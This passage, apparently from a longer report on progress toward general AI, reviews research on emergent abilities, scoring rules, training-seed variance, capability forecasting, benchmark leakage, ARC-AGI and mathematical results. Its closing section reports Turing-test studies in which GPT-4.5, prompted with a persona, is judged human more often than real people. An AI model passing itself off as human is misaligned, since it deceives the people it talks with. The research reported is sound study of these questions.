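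Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. Roughly, the proof shows that no efficient method works for every possible pattern of situations and responses, including patterns constructed to be as hard as possible. Human behaviour is one particular pattern, and it is highly structured. Similarly, finding the shortest route through a list of stops is intractable in general, yet delivery companies plan good routes every day, because real road maps are not the worst case and a nearly shortest route is good enough.

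Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human data are hard to learn from. They would also have to account for every learning method's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others, and that tendency may suit human data. Arora and Goyal rely on such a tendency. They don't explain why transformers learn language so efficiently, but take the measured scaling curves as evidence of that efficiency.

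The reply convincingly refutes the proof that this route can't lead to human-like AI, but it doesn't prove that the route works. Human data might still be too hard to learn from in some respects, for instance in rare situations that people handle well but seldom write about. The scaling curves can't settle this, because they measure average loss on text like the training text, and rare situations barely affect that average.

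## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Loss on ordinary text falls smoothly as language models grow, so a developer can estimate a bigger model's loss fairly well before training it. The bigger model's abilities are much harder to predict. Models of every size the developer has tried might do no better than guessing at a task that the next size up can do.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases like this. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it simply by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They took results from five existing families of language model, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and plotted the scores on each task against the amount of computation used in training. An emergent ability appears on such a plot as a line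 that stays flat at the level of guessing and then climbs well above it.

One of their cases tests three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models got almost nothing right until the version with 13 billion parameters, which did clearly better. LaMDA models followed the same pattern but needed 68 billion. Another is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects such as history and law. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

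A model's developers can misjudge what will make a new ability appear. In the Word in Context test, a model decides whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given a single example. Its developers suspected that its design was at fault and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, which reads in one direction like GPT-3, and the version with 540 billion parameters beat chance.

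*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, puts the full list of claimed cases at 137. The list has weaknesses as evidence of sudden change. PaLM came in only three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters), and results at three sizes can't show whether performance jumped or rose steadily between the second and the third. The size at which an ability appears also varies between models. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance but the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data.

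### How a scoring rule can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

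| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

A model that goes from an average of five wrong tokens to two improves a lot, but its exact-match score only reaches 11%. Reducing the average from two wrong tokens to one then triples the score.

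The same thing happens if the loss follows a scaling law. Since $p = e^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss per token, the exact-match score for ten tokens is $e^{-10\ell}$. If $p$ starts at 0.5 and the loss halves each time the model grows by some fixed factor, the exact-match score goes from 0.1% to 3%, 18%, 42%, 65% and 81%, even though the model improves gradually throughout.

Small tests make this worse. A model with a true score of 0.1% will get zero on a test of 100 questions about nine times out of ten, so it seems unable to do the task at all.

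Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four GPT-3 family models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, scores on the longer answers jumped as the models grew. When the researchers scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make the answer correct, the scores improved smoothly. They also wrote many more test questions, and on these even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. The formula isn't quite right for arithmetic, where one forgotten carry can spoil several digits, and the researchers admit that errors aren't independent. But the measured scores fell with answer length roughly as it predicts.

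They then looked at claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the claims relied on one of two scoring rules, exact match or multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives a full point if the model assigns the right option the highest probability and nothing otherwise. The 92% share is informative because BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and at most five of 39 scoring rules showed any sign of emergence.

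Some sudden jumps may also be due to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules per task and about 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at around a million, although their figures multiply to about 88,000. With even that many combinations, some performance curves will probably jump by chance.

They also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of abrupt change. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got bigger. When they instead scored the networks by the share of photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability abruptly. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a set correctly.

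This proves that a scoring rule can make an ability seem to emerge suddenly, but not that scoring rules account for every case. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they don't rule out that some abilities might really appear abruptly. They call Michaud and colleagues' idea of discrete skills a very interesting hypothesis, but leave open whether it explains any of the jumps.

### Wei's reply

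In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that people usually want the exact answer. Someone who asks what 15 + 23 is wants 38. He said that 37 may be closer than -2.591, but that partial credit for it would be arbitrary and wouldn't tell us much about whether the model can add.

Wei is right about usefulness. A ten-line program with one wrong line often doesn't run, which makes it useless to someone who needs to run it. But a score can jump and still be predictable. Someone who had seen $p$ rise from 0.5 to 0.8 and expected it to reach 0.9 could have calculated the exact-match score in advance. Wei accepts that a smooth measure would be very significant if it allowed such predictions, but he said he had seen no substantial evidence that it did for exact-match or multiple-choice scores.

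Wei's better argument is that some abilities appear suddenly whatever the scoring rule. In a BIG-Bench task that involves converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss itself bends sharply away from its earlier trend. On other tasks, performance jumps at the same model size even under scores that give partial credit. On still others, performance gets worse over several sizes and then rises sharply, a pattern that a different scoring rule seems unlikely to turn into a steady rise. Asking models to write out their reasoning also makes small ones less accurate and large ones more accurate. Wei thinks the reasoning that small models write leads them to wrong answers.

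Critics also said that the jumps would disappear if someone trained enough models of intermediate size. Wei more or less concedes this. Nobody expects one extra parameter to turn a model that fails a test into one that does very well on it. But developers increase model size in large steps. Each PaLM model was about eight times the size of the one before, so even if an ability improves smoothly with size, all of the improvement can happen between two models that developers actually build.

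Two lines of work have advanced the debate since then, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

### Thresholds in loss

A model's size is only a rough guide to how much it has learned. A LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters can beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on MMLU because its developers trained it on more text and filtered that text better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) therefore plots ability against loss instead of size.

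They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested copies saved throughout training on twelve sets of tasks in English and Chinese. They also trained 28 smaller models. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve sets, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. Those four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams called C-Eval, and school maths problems in each language.

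A threshold in loss would produce emergence in Wei's sense. If the amount of training text is fixed, loss falls with the number of parameters $N$ as $L = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, where $L_\infty$ is the unavoidable part. An ability that needs the loss to be below $\eta$ then appears once the model is larger than

$$N^* = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

Du and colleagues tested the objection that sudden jumps in ability are a mirage created by the scoring method. They rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability that the model gave to the right option, which can change by any amount. This probability was also flat at first, and began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did.

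The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, so lower is better. Du and colleagues argue that the early improvement means nothing. On a test where each of four options is right equally often, a model that is always certain the answer is A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores half that, 0.75, but neither model has learned anything about the questions. Havlík says of this dispute that one has to ask what a score means for mastery of the task, as well as whether it changes smoothly.

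This is a good answer to the claim that smooth scores always remove the threshold. But Du and colleagues found a bend rather than a jump, since scores climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2. They reported smooth scores only for the two exam sets, which are multiple-choice. A model has to learn to answer such questions with a letter before its knowledge can show up in the score, so some of the delay may come from the format. The maths problems avoid this issue, but they are scored by exact match. The 2.2 figure also applies only to their training text and their way of splitting it into tokens.

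### When the same training gives different results

Nearly all of these curves come from a single training run at each model size, which is a problem because repeating a run can produce a model with different abilities. Baherwani and colleagues' small models learned to repeat a sequence with some random seeds but not with others.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the results were bimodal, meaning that some runs added the longer numbers well, others did badly, and few fell in between.

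Random variation between training runs can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores zero, and the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four increasing model sizes. The average score over many runs climbs from 9% to 27%, 54% and 81%. A developer who trains only one model of each size won't see those averages. The most likely scores are 0, 0, 90 and 90, which look like an ability appearing suddenly at the third size.

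Something close to this happened in the addition experiment. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. No runs succeeded until the models had three layers. That change was abrupt, but it came well before the size at which most runs succeeded. Zhao and colleagues could draw either a sharp curve or a fairly straight one from the same training recipe, depending on the seed.

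The two clusters remained when a smooth score, the loss on the worst token in each answer, replaced exact match. So Schaeffer's explanation doesn't cover this case. The usual account of emergence, in which an ability appears at one particular model size, doesn't fit well either.

Repeating the experiment with large models would be far too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, and replaced the parameters of the last attention layer and the output layer with random values. They then trained 80 copies on each of several mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. Here are the results for the version with half a billion parameters:

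- With 5% exam questions in the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they failed to answer in multiple-choice form.
- With 10%, one group was still near zero and another was at 25% (the level of guessing) or above.
- With more than 20%, all 80 copies were at around the level of guessing or better.

A version three times larger consistently did at least as well as guessing with only 10%. Bigger models depended less on luck, at least on this task. This is weak evidence of how often chance decides what a leading model can do, because the researchers were watching a trained model recover from damage they had done to it, and much of what it recovered was the habit of answering in the right format. Still, if chance matters at the edge of what a model can learn, a developer's small test run may fail because of an unlucky random seed, and the full-sized model may then succeed.

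### Attempts at forecasting

An ability that appears abruptly might still be predictable. OpenAI famously tried to make such predictions for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. According to Wei, it could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with about a thousandth of the computation. He adds that other behaviour can't be predicted even from models trained with half the computation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 supports both sides, since it is also the source of one of Wei's examples of scores that fall and then shoot up.

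In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues look for early signs of an ability in models that still fail a task. They fine-tune these models, which means training them a bit further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models start to succeed at a smaller scale than models that only see a few examples in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the smaller models may have the capacity for the ability but see too few examples of it in ordinary text.

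The forecast then works like this:

1. Fine-tune models of several sizes on different amounts of task data.
2. For each amount, find the pre-training loss at which performance leaves the level of guessing.
3. Fit a curve, which Snell and colleagues call an emergence law, to show how that point moves as the amount of data shrinks.
4. Extend the curve to almost no data, which approximates a model that has only a few examples in its prompt.

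This uses information that a flat line of failures doesn't show. It also requires the developer to have the task in mind already and to have examples of it. That is reasonable for exam questions but more awkward for dangerous abilities, because the developer would have to assemble a training set for something it hopes the model can't do.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, forecasts when during training an ability will appear, not how large a model has to be. Howe trained 30 tiny transformers that differed only in their random seed, on an artificial language with repeated sequences. All of them learned to copy a repeated sequence, the fastest after 5,650 training steps and the slowest after 7,400. In every run, an attention head that attends to the previous token formed first, and Howe used this as a warning sign that copying would follow.

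The alarm typically came 975 steps before the ability, or about 15% of the run. The alarms came in almost the same order as the models learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be perfect). A sudden fall in the training loss came only about 50 steps before the ability, when the change was already under way. Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on new models. It forecast the right interval for all 10 when the models were wider and repetition was rarer, and for 9 out of 10 in a new artificial language.

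Howe built a language in which attending to the previous token helps for reasons unrelated to copying, then trained ten models that had no way of learning to copy. The alarm went off for all ten. A stricter rule that also required early signs of copying gave no false alarms. Halving the learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, more than doubled the number of steps between the alarm and the ability, so a forecast that the ability would appear in 975 steps would have been badly wrong. But the alarm still came at roughly the same fraction of the way to the ability, about 84%.

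These tests are unusually careful, but they cover two-layer models and an ability whose mechanism researchers already understood. Howe limits the claim to small models and abilities of that kind. Nobody knows which attention heads form shortly before a model learns to deceive someone or find a software flaw, so researchers have no equivalent warning sign to watch for.

### How much warning there is

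Both sides agree that the largest GPT-3 could do sums that smaller versions nearly always got wrong. They disagree about whether anyone could have predicted this. When the mirage paper came out, an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, suggested that people could perhaps put the worry about unpredictable new abilities "to bed", but an ability that develops smoothly is just as useful or dangerous once a model has it.

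Whether testers see a new ability coming depends a lot on what they measure. Take a break-in to a computer network that requires ten steps, all of which must succeed, and use the numbers from the table above. If a model gets each step right half the time, a tester who records only complete break-ins will probably see none in 100 attempts. If the next model gets each step right nine times in ten, the tester will see about 35. Scoring the individual steps would have shown a rise from 50% to 90%, and the tester would have known after the first test that the model already had part of the ability.

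The objection that progress is smooth when measured properly is partly right and useful to anyone who tests models, but it is less reassuring about the models themselves. Du and colleagues found tasks on which even a smooth score gave no advance sign of an ability, and Zhao and colleagues found that a single training run can be misleading. More importantly, developers can only track scores for tasks they have thought of. Wei points out that nobody has tested language models on every possible task, so nobody knows the full range of what they can do. GPT-2's developers, for example, had no reason to track its French, so no forecast would have covered it.

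## Whether the abilities reach beyond the training data

A model can pass a test of reasoning without doing much reasoning. It may have memorised the answer, copied a method from examples in the prompt, or been trained on that kind of question in post-training. If these explained most of what language models can do, the abilities would still be useful, but we would have less reason to expect them to extend to problems that nobody has written about.

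### Are the examples in the prompt doing the work?

Wei and colleagues found many of their emergent abilities by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Lu and colleagues (2024) suspected that these examples explained the results. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes their experiments, which covered 22 tasks and four families of model (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon). The experiments separated the effect of the examples from the effects of prompting for step-by-step reasoning and of instruction tuning, a kind of post-training in which a model is trained on many tasks phrased as instructions.

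Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which tests memory for facts, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests command of the language more than reasoning. Lu and colleagues concluded that anything resembling reasoning depended on in-context learning, and that memory and knowledge of language accounted for the rest of the models' performance.

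Most people now use instruction-tuned models, which don't need examples in the prompt. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) asked whether the tuning adds new abilities or just helps a model recognise what the user wants. They tuned 90 models, working mainly with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, and compared them with base models (the versions without post-training) that were given examples in the prompt. In one variant, a tuned model wrote its own examples, and the researchers gave those to the base model. Like Lu and colleagues, they accepted correct answers that were worded differently, so a strict answer key can't account for the failures.

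The tuned models tended to do well on the same tasks as the base models. Bigoulaeva and colleagues infer that pre-training data limit both kinds of model, and that the tuning data also have some influence. The correlation isn't enough to show this, just as two classes that sit the same exams usually find the same papers hard even if one was taught much better. The tuning was also light compared with what developers now do, so the result is weak evidence about heavier post-training.

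Even if Lu and colleagues are right, in-context learning itself still needs to be explained. If a man who seemed to know twelve languages turned out to pick each one up from a phrasebook in a few minutes, we would stop being impressed by the twelve languages and become very interested in how he used the phrasebook. Nobody wrote code for inferring a task from three examples, and this was the ability that had alarmed Branwen in GPT-3. Havlík complains that the argument over in-context learning misses what emergence is, and he seems right on this point.

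Bigoulaeva and colleagues say that models extrapolate from pre-training data, so they don't claim that models merely recall it, either. But people disagree about how far a model can extrapolate, so calling this extrapolation doesn't settle much.

The finding would be reassuring in one respect, because if a model could reason only after a person had shown it how, people would have a good deal of control over when it did so. But *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* questions whether the finding still applies, pointing out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.4% on school maths problems and that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on graduate-level science questions. Both systems had extensive post-training, so these scores don't refute a claim about base models, but they do make the claim less important in practice.

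### Changing the rules

One way to tell a general skill from a familiar routine is to change the rules slightly. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with eleven tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. For example, 35 + 27 is 62 in ordinary arithmetic, but in base 9 a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 5 + 7 makes one nine with three left over, and the answer is 63. Anyone who understands carrying can work this out, if slowly.

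GPT-4 got all of 1,000 two-digit sums right in base 10 but only 23.4% right in base 9. Asking it to think step by step raised the base 9 score to 38.6%. To check whether GPT-4 had missed the instruction to use base 9, the researchers also asked it which number comes after a given one in that base. It answered 90% of those questions correctly, so misunderstanding explains only part of the gap.

The other tasks showed the same pattern. These are GPT-4's scores when it reasoned step by step:

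| Task and altered rule | Usual rules | Altered rules |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers, in base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Predicting what a Python program does, with list positions counted from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal, with knights and bishops swapped (guessing gives 50%) | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Drawing logical conclusions, from premises that defy common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
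| Finding the third card in the game SET, with one rule inverted | 100% | 61% |
| Placing objects on a map, with the compass turned by 180 degrees | 98% | 9% |

Familiarity seems to matter more than how much the rule changes. Base 9 is closer to base 10 than base 8 is, but base 8 is common in computing. GPT-4 answered 82.3% of base-8 sums correctly without writing out its reasoning.

When Wu and colleagues moved from two-digit to four-digit sums, GPT-4's score dropped from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They suggest that remembered answers partly explain the slower decline in base 10. But a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers to all 81 million possible four-digit sums. It seems more likely to have learned a procedure that works only in base 10, which would be a real but narrow skill.

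GPT-4's score on two-digit sums in base 9 rose to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples. On most tasks, the models that did better under the usual rules also did better under the altered ones, which suggests that part of the skill carries over. Wu and colleagues therefore treat reasoning and reciting as two ends of a continuum. They didn't test people, but they guess that people would cope if they had enough time. That is plausible for base 9 and less obvious for another of their tasks, which involves a guitar with two strings retuned.

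Memorising and generalising may also compete during training. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* summarises work by Huang and colleagues, who found that a network starts to generalise later when it has a lot to memorise. A model that recites its training data at one size or stage of training may therefore generalise at a larger size or later stage.

### Why a model decodes one cipher and not another

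*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses the training objective to predict where models will fail. Pre-training rewards a model for giving high probability to likely text, so the paper predicts that a model will do better when the right answer is likely text, even in a task where likelihood is irrelevant.

A shift cipher is such a task. The sender moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the reader moves them back. With a shift of 12, "Iqxx" decodes to "Well". A shift of 13 is no easier, but it is more than 100 times as common in internet text. GPT-4 correctly decoded a 13-letter shift as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence with a 12-letter shift, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

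The wrong answer is fluent English of about the right length, as one would expect if the likelihood of the sentence had influenced the output more than the letters in the message. Across many messages, GPT-4 decoded 51% correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was not. It could also multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but gave the wrong answer when asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31.

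McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of these tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. The gap between common and rare versions of a task mostly closed. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also sometimes used far more reasoning tokens on rare versions, even when it got nearly all of them right.

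Researchers have continued to find similar weaknesses. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good answers. When the premises of a question contradicted what the models had memorised, the larger model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and the smaller's from 64.2% to 36.0%. The models tended to repeat the familiar fact and ignore the premise. Because these models are small, we can't infer much about the leading ones from this result.

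*The Illusion of What If* (2026) does cover leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It tested six models on open-ended questions about what would follow if some fact about the world were different, and all six were far from perfect. They did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms govern the consequences. But these questions have no single right answer, so an imperfect score is harder to interpret than a wrong sum. Neither study repeats the base-9 sums or the ciphers, so they don't show whether the leading models of 2026 still have those weaknesses.

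### Leaked questions and faulty tests

Altering a task's rules helps prevent a model from answering from memory. Most benchmarks don't use altered rules, and their questions often end up online, where developers collect training text. Radford and colleagues could search GPT-2's training text for copied test questions because they had assembled that text themselves. Outsiders can't search the training text of the leading commercial models.

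A model may have already seen a benchmark's problems during training. SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to change the code, and automatic tests check whether the problem is fixed. Developers used the benchmark to advertise how well their models could program. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit that found leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

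The audit also found that faulty tests had made some scores too low, while answers in the training data had made others too high. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. If a test accepts only one particular solution and the problem description doesn't specify which, a model that has memorized the original fix also has a large advantage over one that solves the problem.

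Leaked answers are a good reason to distrust small differences between models on an old public benchmark. They are a weaker reason to think that the models can't program, because the answers to 500 problems don't help a model write a program that has never existed.

### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. To avoid questions that had leaked into the training data, they used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A program checked every move.

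On easy puzzles, the reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones, and sometimes did worse. They did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Both kinds of model failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. The reasoning models also started writing less as the puzzles approached that size, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the correct procedure in the prompt hardly helped. The researchers took these results as a sign that the models lacked general problem-solving ability.

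In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written with help from the language model Claude, Alex Lawsen replied that the tests were partly at fault. The shortest solution for $n$ discs has $2^n - 1$ moves, so 15 discs take 32,767 moves, and a full list would not fit in the 64,000 tokens the models were allowed. Some versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, had no solution, and the researchers counted the models' failure to solve them as a mistake. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, they did well.

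The point about unsolvable puzzles is correct, but the one about output limits applies only to the larger towers. Gary Marcus, who welcomed Apple's paper, noted that Claude almost never solved the eight-disc tower, which takes 255 moves and fits easily within the output limit. A small error rate might explain that failure, because a gradual decline in reliability can look like a collapse, as in the dispute over scoring rules. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time completes 255 moves in a row 77% of the time, but at 99% per move the figure drops to 8%.

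In Lawsen's test with programs, a model could have written its answer from memory, because programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks. Another result from the Apple researchers is more telling, and neither reply undermines it. A model could make long runs of correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after a few moves in a river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve. The researchers suggested that such river crossings are rare on the web. This resembles the cipher results, in which a task's frequency in text mattered more than its difficulty.

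### Puzzles designed to be unfamiliar

François Chollet, who defines general intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this efficiency. In the first two versions, the player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to other puzzles helps little.

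OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in May 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Even if OpenAI's own figure is somewhat too high, the claim that language models can't do such puzzles is out of date.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, the best language model scored 0.50% at release. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

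On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, which *Agentic Large Language Models* defines as the code around a model that builds its prompts, calls tools and tracks the state of the task. The harness matters in a long game because the only information carried from one call to the next is what the harness puts back into the prompt. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in its prompt.

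ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models, which is sensible. It is less clear which figure to use for comparing Astra with people. Human players have a working memory, so it seems a little harsh to judge the model without a decent substitute. But if a system needs its developer's own software to get the last third of the points, the ability belongs to the whole system, not just the trained network. ARC Prize has said it is not claiming that Astra is general AI.

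### New mathematics

Mathematical research is a harder test of the recall objection than any puzzle, because nobody can recall a proof that doesn't exist yet. The top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, comes close to such research. The best model solved about 5% of that tier in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems between those dates, so the two scores come from different sets of questions. OpenAI also commissioned much of the original benchmark and has had access to many of its problems, which makes GPT-6 Astra's score less independent than it looks.

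On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. They include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, and a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.

Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A Lean proof that passes is very strong evidence that the argument is valid, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript and that nobody had already proved it. OpenAI warns that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Outside mathematicians have had almost no time to check the manuscripts, so it is too early to count 722 discoveries.

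If even a few of the results are correct and new, a model has produced arguments that were not in its training data, which is enough to answer the claim that models can only repeat what they have read. The model probably built these arguments from known techniques, as mathematicians usually do.

### Building breadth one task at a time

None of this shows that the abilities emerged from predicting text. GPT-2 could translate a little although nobody had trained it to. But today's models may be good at so many things because developers have trained them on a wide range of tasks.

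Some details of this training are public. The instruction-tuning method that Bigoulaeva and colleagues used originally drew on 62 public datasets in twelve groups of tasks. OpenAI has said it trained o1 by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, but it didn't publish the details. Companies now build or buy practice environments, such as imitation websites or software projects, in which a model attempts a job and a program scores the result. TechCrunch reported in September 2025, citing The Information, that leaders at Anthropic had discussed spending more than a billion dollars on these environments over the following year. Leading developers generally don't publish a list of the tasks they train on, so outsiders can't tell whether a given ability came from practice.

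The pattern of results fits this explanation fairly well. Programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer, are among the areas where models have improved most. McCoy and colleagues argue that one has to consider every kind of training a system has had. As this would predict, they found that o1 did much better on the sort of problem it had practised but still showed traces of next-word prediction.

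In March, when the ARC-AGI-3 games were new to developers, the best model scored half a percent on games that people can solve. By September, developers had known the format for six months. They may have trained models on similar games, or they may have made models that are better at unfamiliar tasks in general, and the scores alone don't show which. A score from the day a test comes out is therefore better evidence of how well a model generalizes than a score from six months later, and the early ARC-AGI-3 scores were very low.

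But practice on one task can help with others. Bigoulaeva and colleagues note that instruction-tuned models handle tasks that were not in their tuning data. The small model that learned Countdown with three and four numbers also solved many puzzles with five and six, though these were larger versions of the same puzzle. The mathematical results are more impressive, if they hold up, because no developer could have trained a model on the answers. They show a model going beyond its training data within one subject. They don't show whether practice in mathematics also makes a model better at, say, managing a warehouse, which matters more for general AI.

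If models' breadth comes mainly from deliberate training, a long list of abilities is weaker evidence that they can learn unfamiliar tasks, as Chollet's definition requires. A company could still meet OpenAI's definition by building a practice environment for one occupation after another. The limits would be money, time and the difficulty of scoring work such as teaching or diplomacy.

Some abilities are also less surprising because developers deliberately train for them, as when they spend months teaching a model to write software. But developers still don't know everything the model has learned, because skills carry over to other tasks. A model that has practised finding faults in its own code, for example, has probably become better at finding them in other people's.

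## What imitating people does and does not show

Language models learn mainly from text that people wrote, so their output often resembles human writing. Researchers have measured how close the resemblance is, but people disagree about what it shows. Some think that a system which behaves like an intelligent person probably is intelligent, while others think the behaviour shows only that the training worked.

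### Passing for a person

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game, now known as the Turing test, for deciding whether a machine is intelligent. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both claim to be the person. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell them apart.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this game with 126 students and 158 paid online participants. Interrogators chatted with both witnesses side by side for up to five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it over the real person, so guessing would produce a rate of 50%. They analysed 1,023 games, which typically had only eight messages.

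| System | Students | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1 with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1 without a persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The basic prompt contained some recent news, the rules of the game and an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human. The persona prompt added the character of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses a little slang, mostly writes fewer than five words at a time and never ends a sentence with a full stop. When GPT-4.5 played this character, interrogators judged it to be the human, over the real person, in nearly three games out of four. Without the persona, students identified GPT-4.5 and LLaMA-3.1 as machines significantly more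 often than chance, but online participants did not.

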